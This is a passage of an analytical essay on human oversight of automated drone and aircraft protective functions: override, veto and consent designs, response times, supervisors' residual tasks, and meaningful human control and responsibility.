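A system that meets these limits could still do more harm than good. The FAA's baseline for private and other general aviation is 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. If the system prevented a quarter of them, the highest share in the research that Hook and colleagues cite, it would prevent about 0.25 per 100,000 hours. The cruise limit permits four times as many false activations, so pilots would have to survive at least three in four of those for the system to prevent as many fatal accidents as it causes. At the rate permitted near airports, they would have to survive about 39 in 40.

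LeClair and colleagues rely on the pilot when the automation is wrong, and call for a disconnect button, clear alerts and an emergency procedure in the flight manual. They expect pilots to respond correctly in daylight and clear air, but acknowledge that a pilot in cloud must first check other instruments. They also rate a complete loss of the function as a minor failure, which is reasonable as long as someone on board can see the ground approaching.

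A drone with a lost link has no pilot who can intervene. Suppose that half of all dangerous false activations end in a crash if nobody intervenes, and that a pilot on board cuts this to one in 50. For the drone to be equally safe, its dangerous false activations would have to be 25 times rarer, or one every 2.5 million hours instead of one every 100,000.

Proving the lower rate takes far more evidence. As a rule of thumb, N hours without a failure show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/N per hour. Showing that failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours therefore takes 300,000 hours without a failure, and showing less than once in 2.5 million hours takes 7.5 million. LeClair and colleagues had 61.3 hours of test flights, and they recommend large numbers of randomised simulations to find rare failures. But simulations test only the faults that engineers think to include,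 and Airbus's simulations had missed the spikes.

Drone operators could collect the hours in ordinary service by running the function without letting it act, as rocket engineers did before they trusted onboard flight termination. A fleet of 1,000 drones that each fly five hours a day would reach 300,000 hours in two months, but 7.5 million would take about four years. These flights would reveal false and nuisance activations, but few missed ones, because real dangers are rare. Operators would also have to repeat much of the flying after a significant change to the software.

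## Override, inhibition and consent

The disconnect button that LeClair and colleagues call for is only one way to control a protective function, and some others work better for a pilot on the ground.

### Five degrees of control

A function that needs consent proposes a manoeuvre and waits for the pilot to approve it. If the pilot has a veto instead, the function announces the manoeuvre and goes ahead unless the pilot cancels in time. An override stops or replaces a manoeuvre that has already begun. Disarming switches the function off in advance, for a whole flight or part of one. In some cases the pilot has no control over the function.

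| Control | Example | Sheridan and Verplank's level | If the link is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | NASA's "Send" button | 5 | The aircraft does nothing |
| Veto | The countdown before Autoland takes over | 6 | The aircraft acts |
| Override | Stopping an automatic avoidance manoeuvre | 6 or higher | The manoeuvre runs to its end |
| Disarming | Switching a function off before low flying | None | The function stays off |
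| No control | Starship's self-destruction after it lost contact | 6.5 or higher | Nothing changes |

Consent and veto can look alike on a screen, since both show the pilot a proposal and a button, but if the pilot does nothing, the automation acts only under veto. In a time-critical contingency the pilot will often not respond in time, so a function that needs consent gives little protection.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale ranks designs mainly by how an action starts. A function that acts at once and then informs the pilot is at level 7 whether or not the pilot can stop it, so a designer who chooses level 7 still has to decide whether to provide an override. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt more generally that such scales help people design or run highly automated systems.

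Inagaki and Sheridan add a distinction that the scale lacks. Ignoring a driver's steering is hard protection. Making the wheel stiffer is soft protection, because a driver who insists can still turn it. If the computer correctly recognises both the danger and the person's action with probability m, and the person gives way to soft protection with probability b, the shares of accidents prevented are:

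hard protection = m

soft protection = m × b

With m at 0.98 and b at 0.7, hard protection prevents 98% of accidents and soft protection 69%. But when the computer is wrong, hard protection blocks a safe manoeuvre, while soft protection only makes it harder to perform. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting the machine take authority and the human take it back.

A remote pilot who flies with a mouse cannot feel the controls stiffen. The nearest equivalent is an extra step, such as a message asking the pilot to confirm a command that contradicts the automation.

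### Too slow to act, quick enough to stop

A remote pilot who is too slow to begin a manoeuvre may still be able to stop a wrong one, because the deadlines differ. A rescue has to begin while it can still work. A command to stop a wrong manoeuvre has to arrive before the harm is done, and the time available for that depends largely on how long the manoeuvre lasts.

| Automatic action | How long it lasts | Time left after a 15-second response |
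|---|---|---|
| Fighter's pull-up away from the ground | A few seconds | None |
| Avoidance turn | About 37 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Avoidance climb or descent | About 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Autoland in Colorado | About 19 minutes | Nearly all of it |

The lengths of the avoidance manoeuvres are averages from a simulation in which Smith and colleagues tested twelve helicopter pilots. The 15-second figure comes from a NASA test in which drone pilots had to take over from failed automation.

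An override halfway through an avoidance manoeuvre limits the deviation from the flight path but doesn't undo it. A drone climbing at 1,000 feet per minute is 250 feet above its assigned altitude after 15 seconds, possibly close to other traffic.

The pilot also has to work out that the manoeuvre is wrong, and a needless climb looks much like a necessary one on a screen. A long action leaves time to check. The Colorado crew had time to consider their situation and decide to let Autoland continue, but a ground recovery is too quick for that.

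### Automation that only appears to engage

In the second part of their 2019 study, Rorie and colleagues tested what happens when automatic avoidance fails without an alarm. Five active-duty drone pilots flew a simulated MQ-9 from a ground station in 45-minute trials. In the automated trials, the aircraft was supposed to carry out each resolution advisory (RA) by itself, but once per trial the automation failed to engage while the display showed that it had. Sadler (2019), in *Automatic Execution of Collision Avoidance and Return to Course Analysis*, had predicted that pilots would be relatively slow to notice.

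| Average time after the advisory | Pilot flies the advisory | Automation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot first reacts | 2.2 s | 8.7 s |
| Aircraft responds | 6.1 s | 14.9 s |

Noticing the failure took 6.5 of the extra 8.8 seconds. The remaining 2.3 seconds probably came from the controls. While automatic avoidance was engaged, the software blocked commands in the dimension the advisory covered, so during a climb the pilot could turn the aircraft but not change its vertical speed. To fly the climb by hand, the pilot had to click "Disengage" before entering the command.

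The lock kept pilots from contradicting an advisory by accident, but they disliked it. Four of the five found the two steps too cumbersome, and one complained of "too many clicks". The pilots wanted any new command to count as an override. Rorie and colleagues suggest a compromise that would be a form of soft protection, in which the software accepts the command but warns the pilot and asks for confirmation if the command contradicts the advisory.

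Disengaging also left the aircraft in whatever maneuver it was performing, so a pilot who stopped a wrong turn this way would still have had to command a new heading. For a remote pilot, a better override might level the aircraft or hold its heading with the same click, since a second command takes several more seconds.

The 15 seconds could be an underestimate or an overestimate. The pilots had no other traffic or tasks, and because every automated trial included a failure, they had reason to watch for one. A supervisor who had not seen a failure in a year would probably take longer. But all five pilots said the display needed a better indication of failure, and an alarm could remove much of the delay. The test also measured how fast pilots replaced a missing manoeuvre. Stopping a wrong one may be quicker, because an unexpected turn changes something on the screen.

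Sadler, Rorie and colleagues (2020) report in *Display and Automation Considerations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* that all five pilots rated automatic avoidance as useful despite the failures, but only three were highly comfortable with it. A pilot can reasonably think a function is worth having and still dislike being unable to interrupt it.

### What pilots used the override for

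Pilots in the study by Smith and colleagues could stop the automation by moving the control stick. In 120 encounters, they stopped the avoidance manoeuvre 8 times, most often because it was taking them too close to the ground. That version of the collision avoidance system had no terrain data, so the pilots were acting on information it lacked. Eleven of the twelve pilots said they had needed to go against its vertical guidance because of terrain.

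Pilots stopped the automatic return to course 14 times. The software waited until five seconds after the traffic guidance had cleared, then handed the aircraft back to an autopilot. The autopilot sometimes regained the route by continuing its turn through a full circle, back towards the other aircraft. With so few cases, chance could explain why pilots stopped the return more often than the escape.

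Like the simple software, pilots were unreliable at judging when to return. All four severe losses of separation in the study happened because a pilot tried to go back too early. Rorie and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could wait for the pilot's approval before turning back. In their own test, the automatic return often began before the pilot had contacted the controller.

Automation did not seem to make the helicopter pilots passive, though they faced one conflict after another. They went against 9 advisories when the aircraft followed the advisories automatically and 8 when they flew by hand.

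Pilots may not fully follow advisories even when the system accounts for terrain. In *Assessing Helicopter Pilots’ Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2023), six pilots flew advisories by hand in a full-motion simulator. One version of the system never advised a descent below 750 feet. Another treated the ground as an aircraft to avoid, which allowed descents to continue lower. In a hover, pilots failed to comply fully with 13% of advisories from the version with the 750-foot limit and 46% from the other. In every case with the second version, the pilot levelled off or climbed because of the ground.

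That version of the software already took the ground into account, so the pilots were disputing its safety margin. The study doesn't establish who was right. Ignoring the advisories did not lead to a near mid-air collision in any of the hover encounters, but the simulator could not show whether the lower descents would have been safe.

Rorie and Smith report in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* that pilots overrode no advisories in the helicopter flight tests of October 2023. A NASA test pilot aboard a modified Sikorsky faced staged conflicts with a second helicopter, and in about a dozen of them a computer was set to fly the advisories. The pilots called the guidance unacceptable in three encounters but let it continue. In one, the system ordered a 122-degree turn that took the helicopter in the same direction as the aircraft it was avoiding. In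 the other two, it changed a climb to level flight and then back to a climb.

Rorie and Smith think the pilots may have been more tolerant because they could see the other helicopter and knew the test conditions. The flights also stayed above 1,500 feet, which removed the most common reason for overriding. With only a dozen encounters, pilots who overrode one in 15, as in the simulation, would still have no overrides about 44% of the time.

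The pilots did catch one fault as it happened, when the software that translated advisories for the flight computer failed to stop a turn after the advisory to turn had ended. A pilot on board can feel the aircraft bank and look outside, but a remote pilot would need a display that made it obvious the aircraft was still turning without an advisory.

### How the Auto-GCAS team limited the override

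Fighter pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the engineers who tested Auto-GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, on a modified F-16 in 1998 first let them override a recovery at any time. In *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a flight-test engineer's account of riding along on a demonstration flight, Mark Skoog, then the Air Force's test director, says the team changed its mind because a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction had lost the aircraft hundreds of feet of height.

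That is plausible. In one demonstration, the jet was diving at 55 degrees and 530 knots when the recovery began. At that angle and speed, it would fall about 220 feet in 0.3 seconds, even if the pilot's input only delayed the pull-up.

The team then locked pilots out of rolling or yawing the aircraft during a recovery. Pilots could still pull harder, up to the limit of the wing. They could also end the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, so an accidental nudge had little effect but a single deliberate action could stop the recovery. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* confirms that the later version of the system also has an override.

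This division suits a pilot who is waking up. The student who blacked out in an F-16 in 2016 told Edwards AFB, the Air Force's flight-test base, about being confused for "one second" before joining in the pull-up. Under the 1998 design, a sideways jerk of the stick during that second would have done no harm.

Drogoul and Palanque would allow decisions that nobody can override only as a safety tool for when the human is incapacitated. The 1998 design went further by also locking the roll controls of alert pilots. But if the system had been required to check whether the pilot was conscious, it could have gotten that wrong too, and an alert pilot still had the switch. NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, lists this history among the potential hazards to consider before adopting the technology in commercial aviation.

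### When an override does more harm than good

Overriding an automatic manoeuvre helps if the manoeuvre was wrong and does harm if it was right. As an invented example, suppose that 20 in every 1,000 automatic manoeuvres are wrong, and that the pilot stops half of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones. The pilot then stops 10 wrong manoeuvres and about 10 right ones.

| Design | Wrong manoeuvres stopped | Right manoeuvres stopped |
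|---|---|---|
| Any command overrides | 10 of 20 | About 10 of 980 |
| Override needs a deliberate action | 8 of 20 | About 2 of 980 |
| Any command overrides, but automation is ten times better | 1 of 2 | About 10 of 998 |

In the first row, the override stops as many correct manoeuvres as wrong ones. It therefore probably does more harm than good, because stopping a real escape can cause a collision, while many wrong manoeuvres are merely unnecessary. Requiring a deliberate action to override makes the pilot a little slower to stop wrong manoeuvres but prevents most accidental overrides. As the automation improves, an override that any command can trigger becomes harder to justify, because there are fewer wrong manoeuvres to stop and just as many correct ones that it could interrupt.

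Information matters as much as speed. The helicopter pilots' main reason for stopping an avoidance manoeuvre was that they could see the ground. A remote pilot usually cannot, and the aircraft can carry any good terrain data that the ground station has. But the remote pilot may know that a controller has just cleared another aircraft through the area, information the onboard automation lacks. Such a clearance can arrive at any time, so the pilot cannot allow for it before the flight, which is a good argument for keeping an override.

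### What link delay does to each kind of control

A 2.5-second delay from the link and display matters little in a 40-second avoidance climb, but it makes an override useless, and possibly dangerous, in a pull-up lasting a few seconds. A pilot who sees the aircraft pitch up and tries to stop it may be reacting to a recovery that began a second or more ago, and the command could arrive when the aircraft is closest to the ground. A remote pilot should probably have no override during such a short recovery.

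The delay also shortens the time a remote pilot has to veto a recovery. The test F-16 normally displayed its two arrows five seconds before a recovery, and Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighter forces, also describes a prompt before the system acts. With 2.5 seconds lost to the link and display, a remote pilot would have 2.5 seconds to notice the arrows and cancel. NASA's drone pilots took 2.9 seconds on average just to approve an advisory with one click. Autoland's ten-second countdown would leave 7.5 seconds, which is workable for an attentive pilot but not for one who takes 8.7 seconds to notice that something is wrong.

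If the pilot must consent first, the aircraft cannot begin a manoeuvre until its request has reached the pilot and the reply has come back, which leaves less time for the escape. If the link is down, the manoeuvre never happens. Requiring consent is therefore the wrong default for avoiding a collision, but it is a sensible one for returning to course while the link works, because a drone that waits a few extra seconds usually loses only time.

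Disarming is the only one of these controls that doesn't depend on a fast link during the emergency. The test F-16 used actions that were already part of flying as signs of the pilot's intentions. It switched Auto-GCAS to standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear, opened the refuelling door or selected a special flap setting. Pilots could also choose a minimum height, as low as 50 feet for a low-level run.

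Arming a function before take-off gives the kind of advance approval that Inagaki describes, but that approval means little if the pilot doesn't know what the function will do. The Colorado crew could not have knowingly accepted the risk of a blocked runway, because their flight manual did not mention that risk. A remote pilot who must arm a function as a condition of the operator's approval has not really consented either, although the regulator has decided on the public's behalf.

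Disarming a function is dangerous because people may forget it is off, or never learn that it switched itself off. In *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, Rorie and Sadler (2026) took 12 airline and business-jet pilots through drawn examples of collision warnings near airports. The examples showed the current cut-offs for resolution advisories (RAs), 900 feet on approach and 1,100 feet on departure, and proposed cut-offs of 500 and 400 feet. All 12 pilots wanted the current limits changed. They also said it was unclear when the system had switched to a mode that warns of traffic but cannot issue an RA. Another problem was that pilots may think they are safe when an advisory disappears at the cut-off. Some recommended letting an active advisory continue below the limit.

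The pilots were biased towards lower altitude limits because the sessions were a response to the Washington collision and included no needless alerts. Their difficulty with the display is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on which altitude is right. A remote pilot watching several aircraft would be even more likely to miss the change.

If the link fails, a pilot who has disarmed a function can no longer switch it back on. A drone that loses its link while inspecting a bridge might then fly home with its ground protection off. Disarming should therefore expire when the aircraft leaves the area, when a set time runs out or when the link fails. A function that the pilot disarmed because it was faulty should stay off, since switching it back on would give a faulty function control of the aircraft.

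## What is left for the human supervisor

Once onboard automation handles the time-critical contingencies, most of the work left for people suits someone with time to think. One example is deciding when a protective function may be off and when it must come back on. These remaining tasks and powers, called residual oversight, fall before, during and after the flight.

### Before the flight

Somebody has to approve the limits on what the automation may do, such as minimum heights and areas to avoid, along with the emergency landing sites and the terrain map. Stored data can be wrong even in airliners, and in 2013 a working group on cockpit automation told the FAA that some holding patterns in their navigation computers were incorrect. Crews were supposed to catch the errors, but the correct pattern might appear only on a chart they were not using. Comparing a drone's map with a copy of the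 same file on the ground won't reveal errors in the file, so the operator needs a second source, such as a survey flight or recent photographs of each landing site.

The supervisor may also have to decide whether to fly when a protective function is not working. Airlines settle most such questions in advance with a minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be broken, for how long and under what restrictions. A drone operator can do the same, and a written rule is easier to follow than a judgement made while a customer is waiting.

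### During the flight

Much of the work in flight is slow. The FAA's working group drew on records that trained observers made aboard 9,155 airline flights. Only about one in ten went as the crew had planned. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60% and an equipment malfunction on 20%. Drones on short, fixed routes should need fewer changes of plan, but weather and malfunctions affect them too.

People can still miss a problem that develops slowly, as most pilots did with the draining battery in the wildfire simulation. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes a Penn State computer model of a cookie-delivery service in which five electric drones made 60 flights in a day. One drone had a degraded battery, and if nobody noticed, it would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers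 varied who had which information and when checks took place. No arrangement detected the problem perfectly, and more checking meant more work for the team.

The model included no real people, but a busy human team would probably also put off its checks, and if the flight went well, nobody would find out that a check was missed.

The supervisor also has to know whether the protective functions are working. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) points out that automation can hide a failure by correcting for it. For example, an autopilot may keep a drone with a weakening motor hovering steadily by driving the other motors harder, until they reach their limit. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems detect unusual corrections and fail obviously.

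After a protective function acts, the supervisor tells air traffic control, decides whether the drone should continue, divert or land, and checks that its new position does not endanger another aircraft in the fleet. This work can be harder than the emergency manoeuvre. In interviews, the FAA's working group heard concerns that some pilots knew how to respond to a wind shear warning but not how to get back to their normal flight path.

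### After the flight

People review what the automation did, change its thresholds and, if necessary, ground the fleet. They cannot wait for accident figures to judge whether a change worked. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that in a system with one fatal accident in 10 million operations, the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to appear in the accident figures. By then, many other things will have changed.

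An operator therefore has to learn from activations, near misses and ordinary flights. Ordinary flights can differ greatly from the plan. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% kept fully to the published arrival path. A threshold tuned to those paths would have matched about one flight in eight.

Flight recordings alone don't explain why a crew left the path. Holbrook and colleagues found that they also had to ask the people involved, so a review should include the supervisor's account as well as the aircraft's data.

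### What one supervisor would see

This example uses invented rates to show roughly how often each kind of event would reach one supervisor. The supervisor watches 12 aircraft for an 8-hour shift, or 96 flight hours. A contingency occurs once in 100 flight hours, 5% of contingencies are time-critical, and the automation fails in 1 in 1,000 time-critical contingencies.

The supervisor then sees about one contingency per shift and a time-critical one every 21 shifts. The automation fails once in about 20,800 shifts, or 95 years at 220 shifts a year, so only about a third of supervisors would see a failure in a 40-year career.

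| Change to the example | Contingencies per shift | Shifts between time-critical contingencies | Shifts between automation failures | Years between automation failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 21 | 20,800 | 95 |
| 100 aircraft | 8 | 2.5 | 2,500 | 11 |
| One contingency per 1,000 flight hours | 0.096 | 208 | 208,000 | 950 |
| Automation fails once in 100 | 0.96 | 21 | 2,080 | 9.5 |

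A company with 100 such supervisors would have about one failure a year. The company can learn about failures that most of its supervisors will never experience, but only if someone collects the cases and shares the lessons.

LeClair and colleagues' target for cruise over mountains is one nuisance activation in 1,000 hours. If the function met this target, the supervisor would see a nuisance activation about every ten shifts, twice as often as a real time-critical contingency. Two in three activations would therefore be unnecessary.

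The same rates show how much the decision to launch can matter. A two-hour flight has one chance in 1,000 of a time-critical contingency. If the protective function works, the chance of a contingency that the automation fails to handle is one in a million. Without the function, it is one in 1,000. Refusing to launch one flight without the function prevents, on average, as many unhandled emergencies as 21 shifts of perfect rescues from failed automation, which no supervisor could perform anyway.

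### Two views of the remaining job

One view is that oversight becomes effective when supervisors are relieved of tasks they cannot do in time. A person who cannot respond in time adds little safety, but a safety case that counts on that person can hide the need for a better safeguard. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within three seconds had this effect. Without such tasks, the supervisor can concentrate on decisions that people have time to make.

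Bainbridge supports this view for the fastest failures. If a process can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

The opposing view is that automation leaves the supervisor with a rarely used and poorly practised role, and Bainbridge is also its best-known source. "Ironies of Automation" describes designers who see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and both are harder than they sound.

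Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. Automation tends to fail when something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. The operator also doesn't know the current situation well. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to learn what the process was doing. A drone supervisor who turns from 11 aircraft that are flying normally to one in trouble doesn't have that time.

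Bainbridge also worried that operators in 1983 relied on skills from years of manual control, which later generations would not have. The same problem could come sooner for drones, because the FAA's proposed rule would not require flight coordinators to be certified pilots, and some may never have had those skills.

Monitoring the automation is no easier. Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge also calls it "an impossible task" for a person to check in real time whether a computer is deciding correctly when the computer is used because it decides faster and takes more into account.

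Amy Pritchett, whose early experiments studied pilots who ignored collision warnings, argued at a 2026 conference that a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but remains responsible for the safety of the flight (Aerospace America, 2026). Under FAA rules, this applies to remote pilots too. The pilot therefore has to monitor a system that can act on its own, and people are poor monitors. Pritchett wants automation to detect when it is near its limits and signal that it needs help, so that the supervisor doesn't have to sit waiting for a problem.

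Researchers disagree about how much of this a better design could fix. Pritchett cites a 1951 report on air traffic control to support the claim that people monitor badly. Neogi and colleagues point out that the report called people poor *passive* monitors. If so, part of the problem is giving supervisors nothing to do except watch, and making regular decisions could keep them alert.

The supervisor makes few such decisions in the invented shift. If each slow contingency takes 20 minutes, 12 aircraft occupy the supervisor for about 18 minutes in eight hours, and a hundred would take about two and a half hours. Supervising a hundred aircraft would keep the supervisor in better practice, but two aircraft would more often need attention at once.

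Each view is right about part of the job. The supervisor in the example handles about 200 slow contingencies a year and should become good at them. Nobody can become good at rescuing failed automation from an emergency that lasts seconds, so no safety case should assume that a supervisor will. The hard cases are unforeseen failures that unfold over several minutes, when a person has time to help but may have had no practice. Whether to keep people for these cases depends on how often they make a difference.

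### When there is no checklist

Holbrook and Null cite estimates that human error has contributed to as many as 80% of aviation accidents. Holbrook and colleagues describe how Uber, in its plans for air taxis, argued that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and that the safest path was full autonomy as quickly as possible. They object that accident files record the times people failed but rarely the times they succeeded, so any estimate of the safety gained by removing people is incomplete.

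*The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), from the US airline pilots' union ALPA, estimates how many times pilots intervene successfully for each accident involving human error. From 2007 to 2016 there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for each accident. If pilots manage a malfunction on 20% of flights, that makes about 126,000 interventions per accident. Dividing by 0.8, the highest estimate of the share of accidents that involve human error, gives about 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error.

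Many of the malfunctions would have been harmless, so the figure does not mean that pilots prevented 157,000 accidents for each one they helped to cause. But if only one in every 157,000 interventions prevented an accident, pilots would still have prevented as many accidents as they helped to cause. A decision about automation requires knowing how many of those malfunctions a machine could have managed instead, which the union's calculation does not estimate.

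The evidence on unforeseen failures is more useful here, though there is less of it. The FAA working group reviewed 20 major incidents that crews had kept from becoming accidents. Using the group's data, Neogi and colleagues report that malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them (about 11), and that over 45% of those (about five) had no checklist or procedure to follow. These cases show that people sometimes solve problems nobody planned for, but five are too few to estimate how often.

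In more than half of the working group's 26 accidents, investigators found that the pilots were out of the control loop, meaning they were not following the flight closely enough to take over. In about a quarter, the pilots were overconfident in the automation. The group chose accidents that involved the systems controlling the flight path, so these shares do not apply to all accidents, but they fit Bainbridge's warning.

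*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the FAA, analyses 14 airline accidents that ended better than might have been expected. It introduces the subject with United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 whose tail engine broke apart in 1989 and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had thought this so unlikely that there was no procedure for it.

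The crew steered by changing the power of the two remaining engines, with help from an instructor who was travelling as a passenger. The aircraft crashed while landing at Sioux City, Iowa, and 185 of the 296 people on board survived. Other DC-10 pilots later tried to repeat the landing in a simulator, and investigators concluded that pilots could not be trained for it.

Sarter and colleagues chose their accidents because the crews had done well, so the study cannot show how often crews do well. They expect that people will be needed to handle entirely new problems for the foreseeable future. They rely partly on Toews, who wrote in 2021 that AI lacked common sense and could not understand cause and effect. That assessment is now badly out of date, and the accidents are stronger evidence that people are still needed.

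The United crew had about three quarters of an hour in the air after the engine failed. The pilots of the Airbus that landed in the Hudson River in 2009 had only about three and a half minutes after hitting a flock of birds. The captain's choice of the river gave the best chance of survival, according to the NTSB, and the aircraft's automatic protection against stalling also helped. A British Airways crew in 2008 had about a minute when both engines of their Boeing 777 lost power just before landing at Heathrow, and they kept the aircraft under control until it hit the ground.

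These crews were on board and could control their aircraft directly. A drone supervisor whose screen offers only "return", "hold" and "land" could not have steered with the engines, even if they had thought of it. This may not matter for a small delivery drone, which can ditch somewhere empty, but a pilotless air taxi carries passengers. Its operator must either give the ground station more direct control, despite the link delay, or accept that nobody on the ground can improvise in an emergency like Flight 232.

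Better evidence may come from studies of successful flights. Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety* describes how researchers from NASA and Embry-Riddle, an aviation university, analysed captioned videos of simulator sessions to identify what pilots did well. Similar recordings of drone supervisors could show which of their interventions a machine could have made.

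### Whether control in advance counts

The supervisor influences a time-critical contingency mostly through choices made before the flight. Philosophers have studied whether such choices amount to control, mainly because of autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person's presence is not enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has too little information to be in control. Pressing NASA's "Send" button is close to this, although the pilots did use some judgement in ignoring later advisories.

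Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) specifies that this person must understand what the system can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

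One tests for tracking by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed very good at distinguishing wolves from huskies in photographs. It relied on snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Autoland's behaviour over Colorado partly passes this test. It took account of the terrain, the weather and the available runways when landing. But it would have broadcast "pilot incapacitation" whether the pilots were unconscious or content to let it fly, so the message did not track whether they were incapacitated.

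The reasons can come from people other than the one watching the aircraft. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise allows tracking without direct human action at the time. An automatic pull-up can therefore meet the tracking condition while the pilot is unconscious, because the pilot and the designers all wanted the aircraft to avoid the ground.

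Advance control can fail this test when the reasons for an approval change after it is given. The 900-foot limit on TCAS advisories, for example, stayed in place after newer transponders had weakened the reason for it. A drone's emergency landing site can also become unsuitable during the flight. Each advance approval therefore needs an expiry date, and the supervisor needs a way to change the approval while the link works.

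Following an instruction exactly does not guarantee that a system tracks human reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* distinguishes reasons that concern the immediate action from reasons with a longer horizon, and notes that a system can follow the first kind perfectly while failing the second. An aircraft flying the outdated lost-link route that Hobbs describes would have done this, following the crew's instructions into terrain.

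Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use collision avoidance to illustrate tracing. When a pilot has only a split second, the normal policy is to leave the manoeuvre to the system. The pilot should therefore check beforehand that the equipment will allow the right action. A pilot who skips this check and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible because of that omission, much as a drunk driver is responsible for having decided to drink. But the pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so responsibility may trace back to one of them instead.

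A supervisor who approves a list of 200 landing sites without checking photographs of them does not have the understanding that tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

Approving collision avoidance in advance can count as meaningful human control, provided that somebody understood what they approved and that the approval still fits the circumstances. Some writers on weapons reject advance control and insist that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Their objection is weaker for collision avoidance because an aircraft that waits for approval may collide and put lives at risk, whereas a weapon that waits does not fire. Meaningful control does not make a system good, since people can have it over a system with bad aims.

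### Telling real oversight from nominal oversight

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on the risks of advanced AI, argues that human intervention works only if people have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop it. Neogi and colleagues apply a similar standard to aircraft safety assessments, which may not be able to rely on the pilot to deal with a failure if the pilot lacks the time, situational awareness or skill. Together, these sources give four criteria that an operator can test: whether the supervisor has the information, time, skill and means to intervene.

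The supervisor should know which protective functions are armed on each aircraft, what their limits are and why one has just activated. An examiner can test this by stopping a simulated shift without warning, covering the screens and asking. If supervisors cannot name the aircraft whose ground protection is off, they are not overseeing that function, even if the information was on the display.

For every task that the safety case assigns to a supervisor, the operator should compare the time available with the slowest response times, including those of a supervisor who is already dealing with another aircraft. If the slowest responses take too long, the task should go to the automation. If the automation can't do it either, the aircraft should not fly where the task might arise.

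A supervisor should be able to delay a launch, reject a landing site or ground an aircraft without first persuading someone whose bonus depends on deliveries. The company also needs a way to keep operating without the drones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. If a hospital depends on drones for its blood samples, the supervisor may be unable in practice to ground them unless a van is available.

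A record of 10,000 approvals and no refusals could mean that the plans were all good or that nobody was really checking them. The operator can find out by slipping a few faulty plans into the queue, such as one with a landing site under a power line, and making sure they can never reach an aircraft. Faking failures in the live automation would be a mistake because, as Bainbridge warns, supervisors would stop trusting it.

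Supervisors can use a simulator to practice handling the emergencies that automation has removed from ordinary shifts. One simulated failure a month would give the supervisor in the example 12 a year, compared with one real failure in 95 years. The exercises should include faults that the supervisor has never seen. Nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies. The most successful automation, which needs people least often, may therefore require the greatest investment in training them. An operator that keeps supervisors to handle the unexpected should subtract the cost of this training from what it saves by giving each of them more aircraft.

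## Who answers for what the automation does

Even a well-trained supervisor with good information cannot influence an automatic manoeuvre that is over in two seconds. Yet aviation law has traditionally made one person responsible for each flight. Regulators have begun to treat drones differently, but their definitions of a flight without a pilot vary, and the rules for supervising onboard AI are unfinished.

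### When a flight counts as autonomous

EU Regulation 2019/947, which governs drone flights in Europe, defines an autonomous operation as one "during which an unmanned aircraft operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene" (EUR-Lex, 2025). Under this definition, even a drone that flies its whole route by itself is not autonomous as long as the pilot can redirect it.

Suppose a delivery drone's avoidance function ignores commands from the ground for 15 seconds of a 30-minute flight. The phrase "during which" in the definition of autonomous operation could mean throughout the flight or at any point in it. If it meant any point, a drone would become autonomous whenever it lost its link, since its pilot could not intervene. Guidance from the European regulator, EASA, avoids this by excluding phases in which the pilot cannot intervene because an emergency procedure is under way or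 the link has failed. An avoidance manoeuvre that nobody can override fits that exception fairly well, although the guidance is not binding and a court could disagree. The exception would fit badly if the drone ignored commands for part of every routine delivery.

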